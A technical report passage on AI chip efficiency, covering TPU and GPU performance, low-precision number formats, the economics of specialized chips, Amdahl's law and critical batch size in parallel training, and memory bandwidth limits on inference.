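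The core of the chip was a systolic array of 256 × 256 cells. Each of the 65,536 cells did one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle at 700 megahertz, for a total of 92 trillion operations a second. The array read only 256 input values per cycle.

Jouppi and colleagues compared the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) with two other chips Google was using at the time, on six neural networks that represented 95% of Google's inference work.

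| | TPU | Nvidia K80 (one of two dies) | Intel Haswell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (trillion operations/s) | 92 (8-bit integer) | 2.8 (floating-point) | 2.6 (8-bit integer) |
| Power limit (watts) | 75 | 150 | 145 |
| Measured power when busy (watts) | 40 | 98 | 145 |
| Average speed, weighted by use | 29.2 | 1.9 | 1 |

"In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit" compares the performance per watt of whole servers. The TPU server was 17 to 34 times as efficient as the Haswell server and 14 to 16 times as efficient as the K80 server, depending on how the results for the six neural networks were averaged. These ratios include the power used by the ordinary server that feeds each accelerator. Excluding that power raises them to 41–83 against Haswell and 25–29 against the K80.

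The K80 was a fairly weak basis for comparison. Nvidia had designed it for graphics and scientific computing, so part of the TPU's lead came from using 8-bit integers instead of floating-point numbers. Google ran the K80 without its faster "boost" mode and ruled out a newer Nvidia design that lacked error protection for its memory. One of the networks also had to return results within 7 milliseconds, which held the K80 to 37% of the speed possible with larger batches of requests. The TPU's lead varied widely, from 60 times the K80's speed on one network to no advantage on another. The TPU averaged only 21 of its 92 trillion operations a second, mostly because of slow memory. The results still support specialization, since even the less favorable average for whole servers is a 14-fold gain in work per watt over a GPU.

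Google's latest training chip, the TPU 8t, has a peak of 12.6 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, according to Gupta and Mugazambi's *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (2026). That is 137 times the first TPU's peak, though the first TPU used 8-bit numbers. Gupta and Mugazambi say the TPU 8t delivers up to twice the performance per watt of the previous generation. Nvidia's Rubin, also from 2026, reaches 50 quadrillion operations a second, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026).

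### Fewer bits per number

A floating-point number is scientific notation in binary. One bit gives the sign, some give the exponent, which sets the range, and the rest give the digits, which set the precision. The common 16-bit format has five bits for the exponent and ten for the digits.

Shorter numbers take less energy to move and to multiply. The energy needed to move a number is proportional to its length, so halving the length halves the energy. The saving is larger for multiplication, because in long multiplication every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so halving the length of both cuts the work to about a quarter. Horowitz's figures fit this well. A 32-bit floating-point multiplication takes 3.4 times the energy of a 16-bit one, and a 32-bit integer multiplication (3.1 picojoules) takes about 16 times the energy of an 8-bit one.

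Neural networks tolerate low-precision numbers well because each result is a sum of many products, and small errors tend to cancel. Nvidia's GPUs went from 32-bit numbers in 2012 to 16-bit, then 8-bit, and then 4-bit with the Blackwell generation in 2024.

Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so accuracy depends heavily on where those values lie. Suppose one number in a group is 0.8 and the rest are between −0.2 and 0.2. Sixteen evenly spaced values from −0.8 to 0.8 are 0.107 apart, which is too coarse for most of the group. If the chip records the outlier as 0.2, the values can be 0.027 apart. Dally says choosing this cutoff well makes four bits almost as accurate as six. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, stores an 8-bit scale factor for every 16 numbers, so each number actually takes 4.5 bits.

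The most recent halving of bit width brought a smaller gain than the quadratic rule suggests. On the TPU 8t, native 4-bit arithmetic doubles the matrix unit's speed rather than quadrupling it.

### Dally's breakdown of the thousandfold gain

In 2012, Nvidia's K20X did 3.94 trillion operations a second. About a decade later, the H100 did 4,000 trillion. Dally splits this thousandfold increase into four factors. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the comparison to Nvidia's B200, which does 20,000 trillion. Each factor's share below is calculated using logarithms, as in the breakdown of training compute.

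| Source of gain | K20X to H100 | Share | K20X to B200 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | ×16 | 40% | ×32 | 41% |
| Complex instructions | ×12.5 | 37% | ×12.5 | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | ×2.5 | 13% | ×3 | 13% |
| Sparsity | ×2 | 10% | ×2 | 8% |
| Larger chip area | | | ×2 | 8% |
| Total | ×1,000 | | ×4,800 | |

Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. A developer sets two of every four weights (the numbers a network learns in training) to zero, then retrains the network to make up for the loss. The chip skips the zeros, but Nvidia counts the skipped operations in its peak figure, which is why this report lists the H100 at 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second instead of the usual 2,000. Networks without this pattern of zeros don't get this doubling.

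The manufacturing process contributed little because Dennard scaling ended. In the 2026 talk, Dally said that wire spacing shrank by a little less than a factor of three between the 28- and 4-nanometer generations, and that performance per watt improved threefold. This matches the formula for switching energy, CV², at a fixed voltage, because capacitance falls in proportion to size. If voltage had also fallen threefold, the energy per switch would have dropped by a factor of 3 × 3², or 27. The missing factor of nine is larger than the combined gains from sparsity and chip area.

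Dally puts the gain in efficiency at 1,250-fold, a quarter of the gain in speed, so power per GPU rose about fourfold. The efficiency gain is less general than it looks, because the K20X was doing 32-bit arithmetic while the B200 does 4-bit arithmetic. Without the 32-fold gain from number formats, efficiency improved about 40-fold in twelve years. Scientists who need 32- or 64-bit precision for weather or physics simulations can't use matrix units built for 4-bit numbers.

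*Defying Moore* reaches a similar conclusion about manufacturing by modeling an AI chip of constant size whose maker moves from 12-nanometer to 3-nanometer transistors. Arithmetic could run 14.5 times as fast, but language models would run at most 2.9 times as fast because memory limits much of their work. The article also presents a specialized 12-nanometer design that outperforms Nvidia's 7-nanometer A100 and 5-nanometer H100 in simulation, though a simulated chip avoids many of the problems of a real one.

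### Which gains can designers repeat?

Complex instructions can save little more energy. Overhead is 11% of the energy, so removing it completely would improve efficiency by a factor of only 1.12. Number formats can perhaps be halved twice more, from four bits to two and from two to one. Dally thinks chips can go well below four bits, and notes that clever coding can store some values in less than one bit on average, but he expects the next step to be harder than the move from 32 bits to 16. Skipping more zeros is possible in principle, though Dally describes several of his own attempts as failures because irregular patterns of zeros take too much extra work to manage. Adding more silicon to each package raises speed and power together.

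In 2024 Dally expected better number formats, sparsity and data movement to bring roughly another tenfold gain. Hennessy was blunter in his slides: "Easy gains largely harvested." Dally works for a company that sells a new generation of chips every year or two, so his forecast is probably optimistic. Even if he is right, a tenfold gain is much smaller than the 1,250-fold gain of the previous twelve years. This matters for anyone who hopes to keep increasing compute on a fixed supply of electricity. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) shows that, at constant power and efficiency, a developer's cumulative compute grows only linearly.

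In *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), Fuchs and Wentzlaff used data on thousands of chips to estimate how much of the gains in specialized processors came from better transistors and how much from better design. They argued that once engineers have found a good circuit for a task, most further progress comes from better transistors and stops when transistors stop improving.

In Dally's chart, Nvidia's fastest chip before 2019 performs 261 trillion operations a second, and the B200 performs 77 times as many. Shorter numbers, sparsity and the doubled chip area account for a factor of eight. The remaining factor of about ten required more and better transistors and more power. Fuchs and Wentzlaff's argument applies to a fixed task, and chip designers got around it partly by changing the task. They can keep doing so only as long as neural networks still work with cruder arithmetic.

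### How close are chips to the physical limit?

The laws of physics would allow chips to use far less energy than they do today. Landauer's principle puts the minimum energy for erasing a bit at about 0.003 attojoules at room temperature (an attojoule is a millionth of a picojoule). According to Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, a real switch needs about 0.4 attojoules to work reliably despite thermal noise. They calculate that one of today's best transistors uses 30 to 50 attojoules per switching event, and a single multiplication and addition involves thousands of these events.

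*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), by Ho and colleagues, estimates that conventional digital chips could reach at most about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, or 0.2 femtojoules per operation (a femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule). The estimate adds up the unavoidable losses from switching, wires and leakage, and its uncertainty is large. A B200 running at about 1,000 watts uses 50 femtojoules per operation at its peak, or 100 without sparsity, which is 200 to 500 times the estimated minimum. A tiny Nvidia research chip has reached 10 femtojoules per operation, with half of its inputs zero and at a voltage too low for high speed.

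Some papers put the minimum energy per operation much higher. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) gives a typical estimate of 100 femtojoules, citing Ho and colleagues. That can't be a limit for 4-bit arithmetic, because the research chip already uses a tenth of that energy. Physics is therefore unlikely to stop progress soon. The more immediate problem is that nobody has a sequence of designs, like the one Dennard's rules once provided, that would close the remaining gap.

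Some researchers want to compute without digital arithmetic. An analog chip can multiply by letting a voltage drive a current through a resistance, which replaces thousands of switching events with one physical process. Aifer, Belateche and colleagues argue in *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) that chips could save energy by tolerating noise and running without a central clock. They acknowledge that scaling up such chips needs much more work, and that the parts of a program the chip can't run limit the benefit. If the chip can handle the work that accounts for 80% of a program's running time, the program can speed up at most fivefold.

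No brain-inspired or non-digital chip has trained a frontier model. Intel's Loihi 2, a digital chip modeled loosely on the brain, does 15 trillion operations a second per watt in Katti and colleagues' comparison, against 5.65 trillion for an H100. But it would take 117 Loihi 2 chips to match the speed of one H100, and Katti and colleagues consider large-scale use in data centers unlikely in the near term. Conventional digital chips are also improving. Mamaluy and colleagues propose a goal of 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation for non-digital hardware, and the B200 already falls within that range based on its peak figures, which exclude cooling and other losses in the data center.

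### When does a specialized chip pay for itself?

Engineers knew how to build specialized chips long before AI companies bought them in large numbers. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, explain the delay with economics. Designing a chip has a high upfront cost, which its customers have to cover. General-purpose processors spread that cost over billions of users. They also improved so quickly that a specialized chip soon lost its advantage. Their performance per dollar rose 48% a year from 2000 to 2004, but less than 10% a year after 2008.

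A chip that offers ten times as much performance per dollar as a general-purpose processor keeps some advantage for

ln 10 / ln 1.48 = 5.9 years

at the old rate of improvement, and for 24 years at 10% a year. If it is only twice as good, it stays ahead for 1.8 years at the old rate and 7.3 years at the new one.

The size of the market matters as much. Dally says a new GPU takes about 3,000 person-years to design. At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, the design costs $900 million, which is $900 per chip if the maker sells a million chips and $90,000 per chip if it sells ten thousand.

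To see the two effects together, suppose a company needs the same amount of computing every year for six years. It can either buy that computing on general-purpose chips at each year's price or spend $900 million on its own chip design. The table shows how much the first year's work would have to cost on general-purpose chips for the design to break even.

| Advantage of the specialized chip | General-purpose chips improve 48% a year | General-purpose chips improve 10% a year |
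|---|---|---|
| 2 times the performance per dollar | $1.3 billion | $500 million |
| 10 times the performance per dollar | $410 million | $210 million |

For example, the tenfold chip at the old rate saves the company 90% of the first year's bill in the first year, 58% of that bill in the second, and less each year after that as general-purpose chips catch up. Over six years the savings total 2.19 times the first year's bill, and $900 million divided by 2.19 is $410 million. The slowdown in general-purpose chips helps designs with a modest advantage most, because they used to become obsolete before they had paid for themselves.

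AI passes this test easily, because the largest developers spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Most other users don't, and Thompson and Spanuth predicted that computing would split into a "fast lane" with powerful custom chips and a "slow lane" of applications left on general-purpose ones. They expected the split to reinforce itself. As large customers move to specialized chips, general-purpose processors lose some of the revenue that pays for their improvement, which gives the next group of customers a reason to switch.

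Specialized chips can also become obsolete when algorithms change, a risk that the table leaves out. Dally gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model that used an unusual form of attention, the mechanism that relates the words in a text to one another. A chip with an older form of attention wired into it would have run DeepSeek-V3 badly. He argues for building in only what nearly every model needs, such as matrix multiplication, and leaving the rest to software. That is also a good argument for buying GPUs, but Google has kept its TPUs programmable too. Google specialized further with its eighth generation, designing one chip mainly for training and another mainly for inference, which makes sense only if each has a large enough market to repay its own design cost.

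## Why has Amdahl's law not stopped AI from using more processors?

Amdahl's law limits the speedup from adding processors, because some part of almost every task has to run in sequence. AI developers still train single models on tens of thousands of accelerators because they give larger machines larger tasks, and the sequential part of a larger task is a smaller share of the whole. The law once looked like a strong argument against building machines with thousands of processors, and it explains why most programs in the dark-silicon study could not use a chip full of cores.

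### Fixed tasks and growing tasks

Let p be the share of a program's running time, measured on one processor, that programmers can spread over N processors. The rest takes as long as before, so

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

If 95% of a program's running time can be divided among processors, 20 processors make the program 10.3 times as fast and 1,000 processors make it 19.6 times as fast. No number of processors can make it more than 20 times as fast, because the remaining 5% always takes 1/20 of the original time.

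Using 100,000 processors at half efficiency means a speedup of 50,000, so the two terms in the denominator of Amdahl's law must add up to 2/100,000. The parallel term is about half of that, so the serial share is about one in 100,000. A job that would take one processor a year could contain only about five minutes of sequential work.

When Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967, he thought that about 40% of the instructions in real programs were sequential, and that programmers might halve this share but were unlikely ever to cut it by two-thirds, according to HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015). He concluded that parallel machines would run programs at most five to seven times faster. Denning's *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988) recounts that in 1986 Alan Karp of IBM offered $100 to anyone with a practical program that ran more than 200 times faster on a parallel machine. Under Amdahl's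 law, a speedup that large requires a sequential share below half a percent.

Two years later, Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories, for three physics simulations. He pointed out that people rarely buy a larger computer to run the same problem. They use a finer grid or simulate more time steps, and let the program run for about as long as before. The parallel work grows with the machine, while loading the program and other serial chores take the same time as ever. If s is the serial share of the running time on the parallel machine, then

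scaled speedup = s + (1 − s)N

With s at 0.4% and 1,024 processors, this gives 1,020.

Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, argued that the two laws are identical, and an example supports this. Suppose a job takes an hour on 1,024 processors, including 14 seconds (0.4%) of serial work. One processor would need 1,020 hours, so the speedup is 1,020. The serial work is only about one part in 255,000 of that single-processor time, and Amdahl's formula with this smaller share also gives 1,020. Amdahl was right about tasks of a fixed size, but his forecast treated the serial share as a constant property of programs, and it shrinks when people enlarge the problem.

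### How training divides across chips

Neural network training fits Gustafson's description unusually well. In each training step, the software runs a batch of examples through the model and computes a gradient for each one, which gives the direction to change each weight to reduce the error. It then averages the gradients and updates the weights. The examples don't depend on one another, so thousands of chips can process them at once. A larger model or batch mostly adds matrix multiplication, which chips can do in parallel.

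Large models also have to be split across chips because they don't fit on one. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) estimates that training a version of Llama with 405 billion weights takes about 12,900 gigabytes of memory, which is the full capacity of 161 H100s.

Nvidia's main example is DeepSeek-V3 on 1,024 H100s. The model is a mixture of experts, which means that many of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to eight of them. Each token therefore uses only 37 billion of the model's 685 billion weights. Each step processes 8,192 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 33.6 million tokens. Nvidia divides the work in four ways at once.

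| Method | What it divides | In this example | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The batch | 64 groups of 16 GPUs, with 128 sequences per group | The weight update, until every group has finished its gradients |
| Tensor parallelism | Individual matrices | Two GPUs share each matrix outside the experts | The next operation, until both GPUs have combined their partial results |
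| Pipeline parallelism | The layers | Eight stages of consecutive layers | Each stage, until the previous one has passed on its output |
| Expert parallelism | The experts in a layer | 64 GPUs hold four experts each | The next layer, until tokens have gone to their experts and come back |

The other figures imply 64 data-parallel groups, since 64 × 2 × 8 = 1,024. An appendix lists four pipeline stages instead of eight, which would make 128 groups of eight GPUs. Expert parallelism reuses the same GPUs, so it doesn't add to the count.

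A pipeline works like an assembly line. While the second stage processes one sequence, the first stage starts on the next. In the simplest schedule, the eight stages need 135 turns to process 128 sequences, and each stage is idle for seven of them, or 5% of the time. With only eight sequences, each stage would be idle for seven turns out of 15. Here too, a larger task makes the parallel machine more efficient.

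Data parallelism usually requires the least waiting. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which data-parallel chips synchronize once per step, whereas tensor parallelism requires an exchange inside every layer it divides. The system doesn't use tensor parallelism because each expert fits on one GPU, and it still ran a model with 1.2 trillion weights on 512 GPUs. Nvidia advises using as little of the other three methods as memory allows and giving the remaining chips to data parallelism. A faster interconnect shortens the exchanges, but even if communication were instant, data parallelism would need a batch large enough to keep all the chips busy.

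### Why training steps have to follow one another

In each training step, the software computes a gradient from the current weights and uses it to improve them, so the next step can't begin until the last one has finished. At the speed Nvidia measured, the 1,024 GPUs process 1.45 million tokens a second and a step takes 23 seconds. Training on a trillion tokens would take about 29,800 steps, or eight days. Doubling both the batch and the number of chips would halve the number of steps, provided that each step on the larger batch made twice as much progress.

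McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out when this stops being true. The average gradient of a batch is a noisy estimate of the true gradient, which is the average over all the data the batch could have come from. Let G be the true gradient and Σ the covariance matrix of the gradients of single examples. The simplified gradient noise scale is

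B_simple = tr(Σ) / |G|²

The noise scale is the total variance of the single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the true gradient. If the true gradient has a length of 1 and the total variance is 1,000, the noise scale is 1,000 examples. Averaging 10 examples leaves a variance of 100, so the estimate is mostly noise. Averaging 1,000 leaves a variance of 1, so the estimate has about as much noise as signal. Averaging 100,000 reduces the variance to 0.01, but most of the computation has gone into precision that barely improves the step.

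A fuller version of the noise scale takes the curvature of the loss into account (the loss is the model's error on the data). With the best step size, a step on a batch of B examples lowers the loss by

ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B)

A batch equal to the noise scale therefore makes half as much progress per step as an infinitely large one. Averaged over a training run, this leads to a trade-off between the number of steps S and the number of examples E needed to reach a given performance:

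(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the fewest steps a run can take, and E_min is the fewest examples it can use. The critical batch size is E_min/S_min, at which a run needs twice the minimum number of both steps and examples.

| Batch size ÷ critical batch size | Steps ÷ minimum | Examples ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

Since the number of examples is the batch size times the number of steps, the trade-off is equivalent to

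S = S_min + E_min/B

The number of training steps depends on batch size in the same way that running time depends on the number of processors under Amdahl's law. The minimum number of steps is the serial part, and the number of remaining steps is inversely proportional to the batch size. A developer who moves from the critical batch size to four times that size, on four times as many chips, finishes training 1.6 times as fast and pays for 2.5 times as much computation.

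McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on eight tasks, from recognizing handwritten digits to playing the video game Dota 2, and found that the noise scale predicted the size of the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. That size ranged from tens of thousands of images for ImageNet, a large image-recognition dataset, to millions of game observations for Dota 2.

### What newer experiments changed

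The noise scale is a poor guide to how large a batch language models can use. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the largest usable batch directly on two open models with 1 and 7 billion weights. From saved points in training, they started several short runs with different batch sizes, trained each on 2 billion tokens, and looked for the largest batch that didn't noticeably raise the loss. This limit started near zero, rose quickly, and leveled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. One likely reason is that the noise scale's derivation assumes plain gradient descent, while language model developers use optimizers such as Adam, which adjust the step size separately for each weight.

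The short runs may be too lenient a test late in training, when even well-used tokens lower the loss very little. But Merrill and colleagues also checked the result on a full run. They started with a small batch, doubled it twice as the limit rose, and trained the smaller model to a slightly better loss with 43% fewer steps. Large developers also increase the batch size during training. According to *LIBRA* (2026), Meta went from 4 to 16 million tokens for Llama 3, and MiniMax went from 16 to 128 million for MiniMax-01.

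McCandlish and colleagues also found in 2018 that model size affects the noise scale mainly because larger models reach a lower loss, and this part of their theory has held up better. *OpenGNS* (2026) found that large and small models have about the same noise scale at equal loss, whether they are vision, language or image-generating models. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) reports that the number of steps needed at a given batch size barely changes with model size but does change with the amount of data.

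How sequential future training will be depends largely on how the critical batch size grows with data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses an earlier fit by Zhang and colleagues, in which the critical batch size grows as the number of training tokens to the power 0.47. Ten times as much data then allows a batch about 3 times as large, but the number of steps still rises 3.4-fold. If a developer uses ten times as much compute by making both the model and the dataset 3.2 times as large, the work in each step can grow 5.4-fold and the number of steps grows 1.8-fold. Additional chips can handle most of the extra work, but some of it adds sequential steps. It is unclear whether the plateau that Merrill and colleagues found is compatible with this fit.

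Better optimizers can also raise the limit on useful batch size. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) compares AdamW, a standard optimizer, with a new one called FOAM on a small language model and a fixed amount of data. When the batch grew from 0.5 to 2 million tokens, AdamW's loss rose from 3.37 to 3.96, while FOAM's rose only from 3.31 to 3.36. FOAM with the large batch slightly outperformed AdamW with the small one, in a quarter of the steps. The larger batches had only one run each, and results on such a small model may not carry over to frontier models.

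A shortage of data would favor smaller batches, and therefore fewer processors. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) reports that when models were trained repeatedly on the same text, smaller batches gave better results, probably because their noise keeps a model from memorizing the text. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the best batch was 64 sequences, while developers commonly use 512 to 2,048 for models of similar size. With enough time, a small batch on 16 GPUs gave better results than a large batch on 64.

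Min extrapolated these results to a model with 70 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of unique text. Getting close to the best possible loss would take 340 million steps, or 22.6 years on 6,144 H100s. In Min's simulation, splitting the model across eight times as many chips would cut this to six years, a 3.75-fold speedup, and splitting it further wouldn't help. Min calls the example illustrative because the largest experiments used only 3 billion unique tokens. In practice, a developer would accept a somewhat worse model to finish sooner, but the example describes how training time could limit a developer who has plenty of chips.

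### Generating text one token at a time

A language model can't compute a token until it has the one before it. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, a 28,000-token answer takes nearly five minutes, and a company with ten times as many chips can't generate all parts of the answer at once. Splitting the model across more chips speeds up each token until the extra communication time cancels the gain. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, but this works well only when the drafts are good.

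Generating many answers at once is much easier than speeding up a single answer. A chip has to read the model's weights from memory for every token, but it can use each reading for many answers. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) quadrupled the number of answers per step on the same hardware, and the time to collect them rose only from 39 to 68 seconds. The machine produced 2.3 times as many answers per second, although each answer still needed as many sequential tokens as before.

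This matters for training too, because developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the software adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. The model has to generate the attempts before it can learn from them. In a test on competition mathematics, Li and colleagues varied the number of problems per step from 64 to 4,096, with eight answers to each. Going from 128 to 1,024 problems cut the steps needed to reach a target score from 120 to 15, and the time from 11.9 to 8.4 hours. At 2,048 problems, the model still needed 12 steps and generated 60% more answers in total than at 1,024, so the time rose to 14.7 hours. The model was scored only at occasional checkpoints, so the exact turning point is uncertain, but the pattern matches what the critical batch size predicts.

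Long attempts cause a separate delay. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that generating attempts takes 50 to 80% of the time in each step, and that the longest 1% of answers are more than ten times as long as the median. If training waits for every answer, most of the chips sit idle while a few finish. *TIDE* (Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 13 to 30% of GPU time on small machines went to waiting. Coding agents have the same problem, and they also wait for tools to run. In *Heddle* (2026), the slowest attempt took more than four times as long as the median.

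Engineers can recover some of the idle time. In the system that Jacob and colleagues built, chips that have finished generating start computing gradients from completed attempts, and only the weight update waits for the last attempt. This made training up to 1.36 times as fast. Hu and colleagues let training continue while long attempts finish on an older version of the model, which made training up to 2.12 times as fast. Because the model then trains partly on attempts from older versions, they limit how old those attempts can be. Both systems reduce idle time, but neither shortens the longest attempt.

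### Slow chips and broken chips

When thousands of chips synchronize, they all have to wait for the slowest. If each chip had a 1 in 100,000 chance of stalling during a step, a stall would delay about 1% of steps on 1,000 chips and 63% of steps on 100,000. Amdahl's formula leaves out these delays because it assumes the parallel part of the work divides perfectly among processors.

Failures waste more time, because the run usually has to restart from the last saved copy of the weights. If a chip failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure every 26 minutes. Developers therefore save copies often, and Tao and colleagues designed their saved copies so that a run can resume on a different arrangement of chips.

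### Total work and time to finish

Separate runs of a model avoid almost all of these delays because they don't have to wait for each other. A company can answer millions of users' questions on as many groups of chips as it can afford. Suppose it already trains at the critical batch size and then buys 100 times as many chips. It can serve 100 times as many users, or train 100 models of the same size at once. But on the trade-off curve, putting all the chips on one training run would finish it only about twice as fast and require processing 50 times as many examples. Generating a single long answer would take roughly as long as before.

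Amdahl's law now only weakly limits the total amount of work that more processors can do, as long as developers want larger models or have many separate tasks. The time to finish a particular task has improved less, and it depends on how many of the task's steps must run one after another.

Some AI research experiments can run at the same time, while others must run in sequence. Merrill and colleagues could start all their short test runs at once from a saved model. Min tuned the settings for longer runs by starting from the best settings for shorter ones, so each round had to wait for the previous round's results. If a project needs ten week-long experiments in a row, it will take at least ten weeks unless more chips shorten the experiments. A company could try to avoid the wait by running every possible follow-up in advance, but if each experiment has three possible outcomes, and each outcome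 calls for a different follow-up, covering all ten rounds would take 29,524 experiments instead of ten.

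## How do memory and interconnect limit large clusters?

A chip can only calculate as fast as numbers reach its arithmetic circuits. In a cluster, the numbers come from the chip's own memory and from other chips, and both supply them far more slowly than the circuits can use them. Slow memory kept Google's first TPU far below its peak speed. To compensate, engineers try to do as much arithmetic as possible on each number they move, which is fairly easy in training and much harder when a model generates text.

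### Operations per byte

The roofline model puts the problem in one formula. If a program does I operations for every byte it moves to or from memory, then

highest possible speed = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and I × memory bandwidth

On a graph, the limit slopes upward as I grows and then goes flat, like a roof. The bend comes where I equals peak speed divided by bandwidth. An H100 has a peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second, so to stay busy it needs

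(2 × 10¹⁵) / (3.35 × 10¹²) ≈ 597 operations per byte

Multiplying two n×n matrices takes 2n³ operations. If each number takes one byte, the chip moves 3n² bytes to read two matrices and write one, so it does 2n/3 operations per byte. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate that the matrices have to be about 896 numbers on a side to keep an H100 busy.

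Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, has 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100 and 2.4 times the memory bandwidth, so it must do slightly more operations than the H100 for each byte it reads from memory, about 625, to run at full speed. The requirement has risen much more over a longer period, from 77 16-bit operations per byte for Google's second TPU to 312 for its seventh.

Training usually does enough operations per byte of memory traffic to keep a GPU busy. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that each GPU training Falcon-180B, an open model from 2023, multiplied a 12,288 × 6,144 matrix by a 6,144 × 2,048 one. With 8-bit numbers, that would be about 2,730 operations per byte, more than four times what an H100 needs.

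Generating text is different because each new token uses each weight for only one multiplication and one addition. If a weight takes up one byte, that is two operations per byte. The chip can do more operations per byte by generating tokens for several users each time it reads the weights. Speculative decoding also increases the number, because the large model checks several drafted tokens in one reading of the weights.

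| Work on an H100 with 8-bit numbers | Operations per byte | Highest possible share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Generating one answer | 2 | 0.3% |
| Generating 32 answers at once | 64 | 11% |
| Generating 300 answers at once | 600 | 100% |
| Training multiplication from Falcon-180B | 2,730 | 100% |

An H100 takes 21 milliseconds to read a model's 70 billion one-byte weights from memory and 0.07 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. If each reading produces one token, a single user can get at most 48 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic circuits are. Processing the user's prompt is much more efficient because all the prompt's tokens are available from the start and the chip can work on them together. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) describes companies using separate groups of chips for prompt processing and token generation for this reason.

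Serving many users at once slows the output each one receives. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites a November 2026 test of Nvidia's Vera Rubin system by MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group. With five requests at a time, the system produced 804 tokens a second, or 161 per user. With 1,536 requests, it produced 61 times as many tokens, but each user got only 32 a second. For one request in ten under this heavier load, the first token took more than nine seconds to arrive, compared with 0.2 seconds under the light load.

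### High-bandwidth memory

Accelerators get their data from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* defines as stacks of memory chips next to the processor, inside the same package. The short distance allows many more wires than a connection across a circuit board.

HBM is now the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that it accounted for 63% of the component costs of chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon at the end of 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024. The 2025 share could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% if errors in the component prices all pushed it in the same direction. The silicon that does the arithmetic accounted for only 13%. The four companies' total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI attributes about $20 billion of the increase to HBM. These are production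 costs, which are a poor guide to the price Nvidia charges, and they exclude networking, cooling and buildings.

Better transistors could therefore make the arithmetic free without reducing the cost of these components by more than about an eighth.

Chip designers pay for so much memory because generating text takes capacity as well as bandwidth. For each conversation, the system stores a key-value cache of intermediate results for all the earlier tokens and rereads it for each new token. Users can share one reading of the weights, but each needs a separate cache. In the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1, the cache takes 164 kilobytes per token at one byte per number, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes 16 gigabytes. The weights take 70 of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, leaving too little for even one such conversation. A GB300 has 288 gigabytes, 3.6 times as much, but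 its 218 gigabytes left after loading the weights are 22 times what the H100 has left, enough for 13 conversations.

If the cache doesn't fit in memory, the system has to discard parts of it and compute them again later. WEKA, a storage company, and Nebius, a cloud provider, measured the effect on a server with eight Nvidia B300s and 512 active coding sessions. According to Nexithon Technologies, 60% of the prompt processing repeated work that the cluster had already done. Adding shared flash storage for the cache let the same server produce 3.7 times as many tokens per hour. WEKA sells this kind of storage, so the test probably favors it, but repeated work is a plausible cause because coding agents keep returning to the same long context.

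### The Inference Performance Index

Comparing chips by FLOP/s misses most of these limits. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Jason Li, Epoch AI, 2026) introduced an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Li models how much work each kind of chip can do on a fixed set of agentic workloads, in which a model works through long tasks, and gives the result in GB300 equivalents. The workloads have to stay fixed because a machine's throughput can vary greatly with the number of users sharing it, as the Vera Rubin test showed.

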